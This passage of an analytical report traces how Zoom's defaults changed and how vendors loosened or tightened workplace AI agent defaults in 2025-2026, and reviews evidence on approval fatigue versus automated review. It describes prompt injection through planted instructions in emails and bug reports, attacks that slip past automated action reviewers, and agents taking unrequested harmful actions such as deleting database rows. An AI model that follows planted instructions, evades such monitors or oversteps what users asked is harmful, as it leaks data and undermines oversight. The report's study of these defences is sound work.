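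It also meant that a malicious website could make someone join a video call with the camera on, according to *Default Video Setting*, Zoom's bulletin about the flaw. Zoom rated the severity as low, and neither Zoom nor the FTC reported that anyone had exploited it. Jonathan Leitschuh, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Zoom privately in March 2019 and published it on July 8, a year after the update.

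Zoom first defended the server, calling it a "legitimate solution to a poor user experience problem" and saying it was "not alone" in using one. The trade publication No Jitter quotes a version of the same statement in which Zoom calls one-click joining "our key product differentiator". This is stronger evidence about motive than Microsoft's emails about its browser, because Zoom named the prompt it had removed and said that removing it set its product apart from competitors'. Zoom might still have removed the prompt in a market without rivals, since a monopolist's customers also dislike extra clicks.

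Zoom dropped this defence after about a day. Zoom (2019) lists a July 9 update that removed the server and a July 10 update from Apple that deleted it from every Mac, including those whose owners had already uninstalled Zoom and so could not get Zoom's own update. No Jitter called such action against a single app "extremely rare", and reported that the fix left Safari users with one extra click and little other change. On July 14 Zoom added a preview window so that people could decide whether to join with their cameras on.

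### Meetings without passwords

Many Zoom meetings in early 2020 had no password, so anyone who found or guessed a meeting number could join. This caused few problems while Zoom's users were mostly businesses holding private calls. When schools, churches and families moved to Zoom that March because of the pandemic, strangers began joining their meetings to shout abuse or share pornography, which became known as "Zoombombing".

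The harm was immediate and public. EPIC's *In re Zoom* says that a US senator demanded answers on April 1 and that state attorneys general were investigating by April 3. New York City's education department told its schools to stop using Zoom the same week. On April 5 Zoom began requiring passwords and turned on waiting rooms, where guests stay until the host admits them, for free accounts and paid accounts with a single licence. These customers were the least likely to have an administrator to change the settings for them.

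Zoom had tightened two defaults while facing the strongest competition in its history, and there is no sign that it lost users as a result. The FTC puts Zoom's user base at 10 million in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, but those figures count daily meeting participants, so someone who joined five meetings in a day was counted five times. Zoom had reported 200 million for March, so the count rose by half around the time of the change.

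Because of the lockdowns, that growth is nearly useless as a test of whether the new defaults drove participants away. If lockdowns brought in 120 million participants and the defaults drove away 20 million, the total would have risen by the same 100 million. The design of the change is better evidence. Zoom put the password inside the meeting link, so invited guests who clicked it didn't have to type anything. Waiting rooms were more trouble because the host had to admit people. New York's schools also left Zoom and returned in May, after the company agreed to changes for them, so at least one large customer wanted stricter settings enough to leave over the issue.

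The FTC announced a settlement with Zoom in November 2020, sixteen months after EPIC had complained about the web server. Most of the case concerned false claims, including Zoom's claim to offer end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a meeting can decode it. Zoom had kept keys that could have given it access. The FTC also alleged that bypassing Safari's prompt was unfair because Zoom had neither told users adequately nor added any protection to replace the one it removed. None of the five charges concerned meetings without passwords. A company that discloses a permissive default may therefore face no penalty under the same law, however much trouble the default causes.

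The settlement required Zoom to run a security programme, submit to outside assessments every two years for 20 years, and check that its updates would not interfere with other companies' security features. Zoom paid nothing. The FTC's commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. In his dissent, Rohit Chopra argued that deception had helped Zoom win customers from honest competitors, and that small businesses depend on vendors' promises because they often have no security staff. The majority replied that seeking more would have meant a long court case with an uncertain result. According to Chopra, Zoom by then had nearly four times as many customers with ten or more employees as a year earlier. A company that expected the same treatment would have had little financial reason to leave the prompt in place.

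### Who noticed, and who could force a change

| Default | Who noticed the harm? | Who could force a change? | Did a gatekeeper help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android's all-or-nothing permissions | Researchers and a minority of users | Google | Google was the gatekeeper and took seven years |
| Tracking on iPhones | Few users | Apple | Yes, while also helping its own business |
| Apps' access to friends' data | Almost none of the friends | Facebook and the FTC | No company controlled access to Facebook except Facebook |
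| Zoom's hidden web server | A researcher, after about eight months | Zoom and Apple | Yes, two days after publication |
| Zoom meetings without passwords | Participants, immediately | Zoom, under pressure from customers and officials | No |

How visible the problem was best explains how long each default lasted. Zoom changed its password settings within weeks of the first wave of intrusions, which everyone in the meetings could see. The web server stayed in place for months after Leitschuh reported it privately, but for only two days after he published his report. Friends' data stayed open to new apps for seven years. This is only a pattern across four companies, but it agrees with the studies of software patches, in which public disclosure made vendors act sooner.

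Apple was a useful gatekeeper against Zoom partly because it had little to gain from harming Zoom. The owners of workplace platforms have similar power over outside agents, but they sell competing agents, so they have more to gain from using it. Nobody has comparable power over a platform owner's own agent. If Slackbot shipped with a dangerous default, no other company could remove it from Slack overnight the way Apple removed Zoom's server.

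### Where workplace agents differ

App review and developer vetting mainly defend against dishonest or careless developers. A phone app runs the code its developer wrote, so a reviewer can test it and learn roughly what it will do. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads, so a platform owner could approve an honest vendor's agent that later follows an outsider's instructions and leaks a file. Such prompt injection doesn't require a developer willing to pass on data, as the quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica affair did. Reviewing connectors one at a time has a similar weakness, because an agent can combine permissions that are fairly safe separately but risky together.

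Asking for permission at the time of use, as Android has since 2015, is in one respect more helpful with agents than with phone apps, because the prompt can show the actual recipient and attachment. It is also much more tiring, because a phone app usually asks for access to contacts once, while an agent that asks before sending each of 30 emails a day would produce about 7,500 prompts in a working year. Google's old worry that people would approve everything, for which Vista's prompts had already provided some evidence, is more serious at that volume.

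Zoom's password put little burden on users because the meeting link could include it, letting the software distinguish invited guests from intruders without asking anyone. No equally easy check exists for planted instructions, so an agent's vendor has to restrict what the agent reads or does, or have someone check its actions. Each of these burdens the customer more than Zoom's password did.

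## How agent defaults changed in 2025 and 2026

Vendors of workplace agents changed their defaults many times between November 2025 and December 2026, loosening them more often than tightening them. Most of the looser defaults made agents available to more people or replaced approval prompts with automated review. The clearest tightening involved credentials.

### What counts as a change

The table covers agents from the three main platform owners, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Cursor, a coding tool whose agents can also respond to Slack messages. Cursor became Grok Build on November 30, 2026, but kept the software that runs its agents (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Coding agents are useful here because their vendors document approval settings in unusual detail and because Anthropic later extended its coding agent's default to most of its other apps.

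Each entry in the table is based on a document, nearly always the vendor's own, that shows what a customer gets without changing any settings. "Looser" means that this customer ended up with an agent that more people could use, that read more data or that asked for permission less often. A looser default isn't necessarily more dangerous, since automated review may catch actions that people would have approved without much scrutiny. New products have no earlier default, so the table gives their starting one.

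| Date | Change | Dimension | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft launches its Opal agent switched off | Availability | New, conservative |
| Dec 2025 | Microsoft's Researcher and Analyst stay available where administrators have disabled agents | Availability | Looser |
| Apr 2026 | Google's Gemini starts searching a company's mail, chats, calendars and files by itself | Data access | Looser |
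| Apr 2026 | ChatGPT workspace agents are off for Enterprise and ask before write actions, but need shared logins in Slack | Availability, approval, credentials | New, mixed |
| Jun 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot app installs itself unless administrators opt out | Availability | Looser |
| Jun 2026 | Copilot Cowork leaves preview and requires an administrator to enable billing | Availability | Tighter |
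| Apr–Aug 2026 | An option to remember approvals disappears from a Cowork help page | Duration | Unclear |
| Jul 2026 | Built-in Teams agents leave an organisation-wide setting | Availability | Looser |
| Aug 2026 | Automated review replaces most prompts in Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | Approval | Looser |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI's Codex blocks credential use in untrusted projects but retires a strict approval setting | Credentials, approval | Mixed |
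| Sep 2026 | GitHub's Copilot gains the power to approve code changes, switched off | Approval | New, conservative |
| By Sep 2026 | Cursor gives each team automation its own service account | Credentials | Tighter |
| Oct 2026 | Automated review becomes the default in most Claude apps on the same plans | Approval | Looser |
| Dec 2026 | Anthropic merges Claude's chat and Cowork on Team plans unless an owner declines | Availability | Looser |

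Of the eleven changes to existing products, seven loosened a default and two tightened one. These totals are only a rough guide. Microsoft's changes are easier to find because it publishes dated notices for administrators, while other vendors often just edit a help page. The changes also differ greatly in importance. For example, installing an app on more computers matters less than letting an agent act without asking.

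Vendors also added optional controls that left the defaults unchanged, several of them for customers who wanted stricter rules. In May 2026, Microsoft let administrators restrict or block sharing of employee-built agents, according to Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents*. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a June setting that stops developers from skipping permission prompts ("yolo mode"). In September, Microsoft (2026) listed a switch in development that would make an agent pause for approval before using a particular tool, regardless of the agent's instructions.

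These controls help organisations that have someone to set them. A firm that never changes its settings gets the looser default and none of the new restrictions. This is close to Anderson's prediction that software vendors will leave security to their customers.

### When an administrator's "off" covers less

Microsoft 365 has a general setting for who may use agents in Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Since December 2025, that setting has no longer fully controlled two Microsoft agents, Researcher and Analyst. According to Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), both remain available to everyone with a Copilot licence even if an administrator has chosen "No users". That choice removes them from the navigation bar, but people can still open them from Copilot's tools. To block access completely, an administrator has to block each agent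 individually.

Microsoft made a similar change in July 2026 to Teams, its messaging and meetings product. Teams has several built-in agents, including Facilitator for meetings and Channel Agent for group channels. Administrators could previously turn them off with one organisation-wide setting that also turned off Microsoft's other Teams apps. Microsoft moved the agents to a separate page, where administrators can allow or block each one and assign it to particular people (Microsoft, 2026).

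These controls are better, but the old setting did not carry over. If an organisation had turned Microsoft's apps off and had never configured the agents individually, the agents became "allowed". For example, if a law firm had used the general setting to keep AI agents out of its meetings, its lawyers could use Facilitator after mid-July unless the firm had noticed the change and blocked it. Microsoft told administrators that they did not need to act before the rollout, but recommended that they review their settings. In the notice's summary, Microsoft mentioned improved control but not the change in availability. It did not say how many organisations were affected.

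Anthropic made a comparable change to Team plans on December 1, when it merged Claude's chat with Cowork, its agent for longer tasks (unrelated to Microsoft's product of the same name). In the merged version, a conversation that begins as chat can move into a cloud computer, where Claude runs code and works with files, without the user choosing an agent. According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, the merged version does not need the older Cowork setting to be on. An owner who had already turned Cowork off therefore also had to select "Keep disabled" to opt out of the merged version.

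Nothing changes if the owner has turned off cloud code execution, but turning it on later also turns on the merged version. "Keep disabled" is also temporary, because Anthropic plans to retire the separate version on February 1, 2027.

In the Teams and Claude cases, the vendor respected a specific refusal but not a general one. Facilitator stayed blocked for administrators who had blocked it by name, but not for those who had only turned off all Microsoft's apps. A vendor can therefore loosen a default without overriding any setting, by changing a product so that the setting no longer covers it.

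The theory of two-sided markets suggests that platform owners have a reason to do this for their own agents. But Anthropic doesn't own a workplace platform, so platform owners can't be the only ones with a motive. Vendors are also merging products, and a separate switch for the agent makes less sense once chat and agent are the same product. That explains why the old switch had to be removed, but not why "off" on the old switch became "on" for the new product.

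Two of Microsoft's agents, by contrast, required an administrator to enable them, though caution may not have been the reason. Microsoft (2025) launched Opal, an agent that operates websites on a cloud computer, switched off for every organisation. Administrators had to create a pool of cloud computers and list the websites Opal could visit, so it could hardly have worked from the first day even if it had been switched on. Copilot Cowork began in an early-access programme called Frontier. When it became generally available in June 2026, nobody outside that programme could use it until an administrator had enabled usage-based billing, and early users kept only temporary access, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork generally available today*. The billing requirement protects customers from surprise charges and ensures that Microsoft gets paid, and as a side effect it lets an administrator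 decide whether staff can use the agent.

Microsoft (2025) scheduled automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app to resume in June 2026 outside the European Economic Area. This is the weakest loosening of defaults in the table, because it gives more people the app but Cowork inside it still requires billing.

### Wider access to company data

Before April 2026, people who wanted Gemini to use their work files often had to supply them. With Workspace Intelligence, Gemini searches Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive by itself. Google says this spares users from providing context with every request. Gemini still reads only what the user could already open.

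When Gemini finds emails itself, the user no longer selects all the text that reaches the model. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a client's complaints. Previously she might have attached three emails she had read. Now Gemini might also find a fourth, from a stranger, containing planted instructions. Because she didn't select that email, she is less likely to notice that something is wrong with it.

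Slackbot's search is similarly broad, covering all public channels and any private ones its user belongs to. Slack advertises this reach as something other agents lack. This is the clearest case of a vendor selling a permissive default by comparing it with rivals, much as Zoom did with one-click joining. However, Slack doesn't say it chose the default because of those rivals, and an assistant needs to be able to find information to be useful, even without competition.

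### From approval prompts to automated review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In early 2026 it asked for approval before every file edit and command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative". Developers who disliked the prompts could turn off all permission checks, at the risk of letting Claude delete or leak something.

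In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode as an optional alternative. Software called a classifier checks each action before Claude takes it, allowing those that look safe and blocking those that look destructive or likely to leak data. Anthropic launched it as a research preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage.

Five months later, on August 7, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from August 14. In an October 22 update, it extended this default to most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. Large Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic had planned to switch them within about a month of the August announcement, but in October it was still promising to email their administrators before doing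 so.

Auto mode made Claude Code stricter for some users. Many developers had allowed it to run whole classes of command without asking, such as anything written in Python, which lets an agent do almost anything. Auto mode checks these commands despite the broad permissions. It is also designed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

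The August change is largely consistent with better safeguards being the reason for it. Anthropic introduced the check first, tested it against human approval and published error rates with the new default. Less evidence supports the October extension. Anthropic states that its published data are specifically for Claude Code, while its other apps are used for many other kinds of work. The tests went beyond programming to include planted instructions in browser tasks, but they don't show how often the classifier would let through an email to the wrong client.

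OpenAI's Codex, the main rival to Claude Code, relies more on restricting where the agent can act. By default, it works in a sandbox with no network access, where it can edit files and run commands without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its web search uses a stored index instead of live pages, which reduces its exposure to instructions newly planted in those pages.

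In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent answers Codex's approval requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. Auto-review was still optional in the summer of 2026, when Claude Code's automated review became the default.

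The difference between the two products is easiest to see in who checks a few ordinary actions:

| Action | Claude Code, old default | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, default | Codex, Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a file in the project | A person | Software | Nobody | Nobody |
| Run a command in the project, offline | A person | Software | Nobody | Nobody |
| Upload a file to an outside site | A person | Software | A person | Software |

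Codex therefore interrupted people less than Claude Code did before August, but it kept a person in charge of the riskiest step, sending data off the computer. Neither product is looser in every respect, because Claude Code's auto mode checks more kinds of action, while Codex's sandbox works even if a reviewer misjudges an action.

OpenAI's August changes to Codex tightened some safeguards and loosened others. According to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026), one release stopped the agent from using credentials in projects that the user had not marked as trusted, let users hand approvals to Auto-review with a single flag, and removed a shortcut named "full-auto". The shortcut had not given the agent full access, so removing it was less of a restriction than the name suggests. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI also retired an approval setting named "untrusted",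 which had made Codex ask before running commands that could change anything, even inside the sandbox. Developers who want those prompts back have to write their own rules for each kind of command.

In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off a safety check on its Copilot agent but left the check on by default, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code and the automated workflows that test it. Those workflows may have access to passwords, so a person has to approve them before they run on code the agent wrote, unless an administrator has turned the check off. GitHub acknowledged that the check slowed developers down and that dropping it carried risks.

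In September GitHub let Copilot approve proposed code changes. If a project requires one approval, Copilot's is enough, so it can replace a human reviewer. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). That default may change, since Claude's auto mode was also optional at first.

### Approvals in office agents

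ChatGPT workspace agents, which OpenAI's business customers build for repeated tasks, still ask a person for approval before each write action by default. The builder can often change this setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask", or decide action by action, though OpenAI advises caution with workflows that send, edit, post or delete things. This default is more conservative than Claude's auto mode, but one builder can turn it off for everyone who uses the agent.

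According to Slack's guide, Slackbot asks for confirmation before it edits a shared canvas, a Slack document that several people can work on. The guide gives no general rule for other actions that change content, so this confirmation step is weak evidence of how cautious Slackbot is overall.

Copilot Cowork is harder to classify because Microsoft's descriptions of it kept changing. In April 2026, a Microsoft help page listed options to approve an action once, reject it, or choose "Approve & Remember" to skip similar prompts. Prompts for medium- and high-risk actions also showed a risk level (Microsoft, 2026). In June, another Microsoft guide called the "Approve & Remember" option "Always allow". By August, the help page listed only buttons to approve or cancel an action.

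Microsoft may have removed the option, which would make approval stricter, or it may only have shortened the page, which by then also covered personal accounts. Other parts of the August page suggest looser approval. Microsoft now wrote that Cowork asks before "certain actions", and that for scheduled tasks it may collect approvals during setup so that later runs need nobody present. If an employee approves a weekly report to a client during setup, one click could cover 50 emails a year, whereas "Always allow" lasted only until the end of a conversation.

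### Shared logins in Slack

A workspace agent running in ChatGPT can pause to ask the user to log in to an application such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that this doesn't work in Slack, because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who calls the agent. The builder therefore has to connect every application in advance with one login, which the agent uses for everyone.

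If a sales manager connects her own Drive account to the agent, everyone in the channel can have it read her files. If the connection also allows write actions, they may be able to edit or send files in her name. OpenAI recommends a service account, a login that belongs to the agent instead of a person, with only the access the task needs. If builders use a personal login, OpenAI advises them to keep the agent in a trusted channel with no outsiders.

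A builder's limits on what the agent may request do not filter the results. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A different search could still return an email containing that word. In Slack, the agent also has one memory per channel, rather than one per user as in ChatGPT, so something it learns from one member could appear in a reply to another.

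OpenAI attributes its agent's use of shared logins to a limit of Slack's, so competition is not an obvious cause. But the arrangement does affect competition. Slackbot, the platform owner's agent, works with each member's own permissions, which gives it safer credentials than OpenAI's agent has in the same channel. An outside agent can also avoid relying on shared logins, as Anthropic's agent for Slack does when it uses a member's personal connectors with her permission. OpenAI could presumably build something similar, though it would require an extra step from each user.

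Cursor made its shared credentials safer during 2026. Its automations are agents that start automatically on a schedule or after an event, such as a new Slack message or a bug report. In May, Cursor's *Automations* described a team's team-owned automations as sharing one service account. By September, each team-owned automation had its own, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, a dated log of the company's documentation. The log records when Cursor clarified the description, so the change itself may have come earlier.

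Separate accounts limit what a misled agent can reach. If one automation reads bug reports from the public and another updates the payroll system, an account they share may need access to both. An attacker who plants an instruction in a bug report could then reach payroll. With separate accounts, the attacker could reach only what the bug-report agent needs. Some older automations continue to share an account until someone saves them again, which is least likely to happen with neglected ones.

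Other Cursor defaults remain permissive. Automations can propose code changes, operate a computer and keep notes between runs unless someone turns these abilities off. Cursor warns in its November documentation that untrusted input could produce misleading notes that affect later runs. An optional feature also lets colleagues send instructions to one another's agents. Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* describes the risk that a colleague with few permissions could tell an agent to use its creator's credentials.

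Credentials may be easier to tighten than approvals because most people never notice credentials. Giving each automation its own account barely affects users, as with Chrome's sandbox, while every added approval prompt interrupts someone. If so, competition for users would push vendors to cut prompts but leave them free to improve credentials.

### The defaults in December 2026

| Product | What happens if nobody changes the settings | Latest documentation |
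| --- | --- | --- |
| Slackbot | Every member can use it, with her own permissions | November 2026 |
| Workspace Intelligence | Gemini searches Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive | April 2026 |
| Built-in Teams agents | Allowed | July 2026 |
| Copilot Cowork | Nobody can use it until an administrator enables billing; it then asks before sending or posting | August 2026 |
| Claude Code and most Claude apps | Automated review on Pro, Max and Team plans | October 2026 |
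| Codex | Works freely in an offline sandbox and asks a person before leaving it | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Off at launch for Enterprise; ask before write actions | June 2026 |
| Grok Build (Cursor) automations | Run with their creator's login unless an administrator chooses a service account | November 2026 |

The older entries are less certain because vendors often change these settings without announcing it. OpenAI's settings are the most likely to have changed, since Codex had several permission changes in August alone.

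### The reasons vendors give

Anthropic justifies auto mode mainly by safety and convenience. It argues that people approve prompts out of habit, and reports that automated review matched or beat human review on every measure it tested. It also wants Claude to work for hours without stopping, which makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical for large tasks. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, calls human oversight "the bottleneck" once sessions last hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also says that customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose to adopt it and may already have been heavier users.

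OpenAI similarly reasons that without automated review, agents' actions would often get no review at all. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex users had to choose between frequent approval requests and full-access mode until auto-review gave them an option in between.

Whether that justifies a new default depends on who switches. Suppose 30 of 100 users work in full-access mode, with an expected harm of 10 each, and 70 answer prompts, with an expected harm of 2 each, for a total of 440. If automated review has an expected harm of 3 per user and everyone moves to it, the total falls to 300, although the 70 are slightly worse off. If only the 70 move, the total rises to 510. Anthropic does not change the setting for users who have set their own default, though it may ask them once whether they want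 to switch. Its argument that auto mode is safer than full-access mode therefore supports offering auto mode as an option more than it supports making it the default. The case for the new default depends mostly on whether automated review is also safer than having users answer prompts, in which case both groups gain by moving.

Companies give weaker reasons for widening availability and data access. Microsoft cites customer feedback for Researcher and Analyst, and simpler administration for the Teams change. Google cites the performance of its AI features. Unlike Anthropic with auto mode, neither company included evidence in its announcement that the looser setting was safe.

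Hardly any vendor mentions a competitor. Apart from Slack's remark about other agents, the main exception is Anthropic's August announcement, which includes a test it commissioned comparing Claude Code with Codex. In that test, planted instructions never succeeded against Claude in auto mode and sometimes succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review since the test. Customers benefit when vendors compete on resistance to attack, but this comparison accompanied a default with fewer prompts, and competition may well have encouraged both the better resistance and the fewer prompts.

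The settings vendors use for their own staff are a partial check on the effect of competition, because no rival is competing for those users. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its staff, and Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI uses Auto-review internally for long tasks. Both companies evidently find automated review useful in their own work. But staff also test products that their employer hopes to sell, so their settings aren't fully independent of the market.

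### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

In August, Anthropic faced competition from Codex, which already interrupted people less and had offered automated review since April. Anthropic's new default also followed months of tests, arrived when the company had a model built for long tasks, and removed prompts that users were approving almost automatically. Competition, better safeguards, convenience and useless prompts could each explain the timing of the change.

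The order of events can also mislead about whether one company was responding to another. Vaughan dates the Codex release that made Auto-review easier to turn on to August 7, the day Anthropic announced its new default. Neither company could have built its change in response to the other's announcement that day, but if one had released its change two weeks later, it would have looked like a response. The companies may have been responding to each other's earlier products, or to the same complaints from developers.

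Such coincidences are common when many companies are changing their products at once. Companies other than Anthropic made eleven of the fourteen changes in the table, or nearly one a month. If the dates of those eleven were random, the chance that at least one fell in the month before Anthropic's announcement would be almost 60%, and the chance that at least one fell in the two months before it would be over 80%. Counting optional settings and other vendors would raise both figures.

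New competitors were also arriving. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, and its AI business launched an office agent, Grok Bot, in August. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* describes the launch as a response to falling behind in agents. Almost any default that changed in the summer of 2026 changed soon after a major move by a rival.

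Whether a change came with a better model or a new safeguard against misuse is better evidence of its cause than its date. Microsoft cited neither when it kept Researcher and Analyst available and moved the built-in Teams agents out of the general setting. Users' habit of clicking through approval prompts can't explain those changes either, because they did not involve such prompts. The remaining explanations are competition, customer demand for the agents, and Microsoft's interest in getting people to use what it sells. A monopolist would also want people to use its products, so even these cases do not show that competition caused the changes.

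## Experiments and usage data on human approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify automated review partly by arguing that approval prompts no longer protect anyone, because people who see too many stop reading them. The evidence for this effect, known as approval fatigue, is good in coding, where prompts often show commands that users barely look at. The evidence is weaker for office work, and neither company has published a test of whether fewer or clearer prompts would work as well as automated review.

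### A dangerous command in every session

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

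The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having them also check everything it let through would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. But fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, not understood the commands, or seen no reason to protect a test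 environment.

The study's biggest weakness is its artificial setting. Testers had no code of their own to lose and, like participants in the browser-warning experiments, may have felt safe. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a less obvious command would probably have fooled more of them. The true figure could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that to match auto mode's.

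Software that blocked everything would score 100% in the experiment, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. Gusto, a customer that sells software to small businesses, found that auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is working, but some of those blocks could have been false alarms.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research used artificial attacks designed to find auto mode's failures. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

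No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Anthropic paid for it, chose the comparison and published the result when it announced the new default, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### What users approve and what they switch off

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). As with Windows Vista's prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Codex's Auto-review is software and doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

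When Claude instead presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they do push back on some kinds of request. But people often reject a plan because they want something done differently, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. An account manager might approve a plan to "email the client the latest figures" and never see that the agent later chose the wrong address.

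Users' settings are better evidence that approval prompts have stopped protecting them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with allow-rules. If the latter, about 24% of all users had a rule this broad. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

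Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used full-access mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in full-access mode. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI who let Codex run every command beginning with "python". With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

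These figures make the old default look even less protective. If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands in sessions with prompts, and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, people stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall. This estimate assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and it would be lower if it accounted for allow-rules.

However, users who turn off prompts can still be supervising the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching the work instead of answering prompts. They could then catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but may be too late to stop a single harmful command.

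*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of the others). Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either, since 70% of developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could affect both whether they heard of problems and how many actions they approved.

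People may also overestimate how carefully they read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 107 software practitioners, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed errors that caused a visible failure, but were often highly confident while missing errors that produced no warning. The experiment tested how people check finished work, but approval may have the same problem, since a prompt for a harmful action can look just like a routine one.

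### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

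These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 with auto mode. Then 6.3% and 2.4% would come to about six and seven harmful sessions, so auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Auto mode could have more harmful sessions if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. That is plausible because Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck, and a longer session has more chances to be flagged. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

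Auto mode was also still optional in May and June, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action himself when Claude has access to live systems. If many people do this, the riskiest work will go to manual approval, and serious accidents will be more common there even if people review it well.

Auto mode may have reduced harm. The comparison's result is consistent with the experiment but adds little to its evidence. A better test would randomly assign similar users to manual approval or auto mode and count serious harm across all their sessions.

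### Approving emails is different from approving commands

People might be better at approving emails than commands. A developer may need several minutes to work out what a one-line command does, while an account manager can often see at a glance that an email is going to the wrong client. She may also know facts that aren't in the software, such as that her contact left the company last month.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of this. In it, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar, travel and spending tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

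| How participants controlled the agent | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved or refused every action | 18 | 60% |
| Software allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Set their own rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 11 | 40% |

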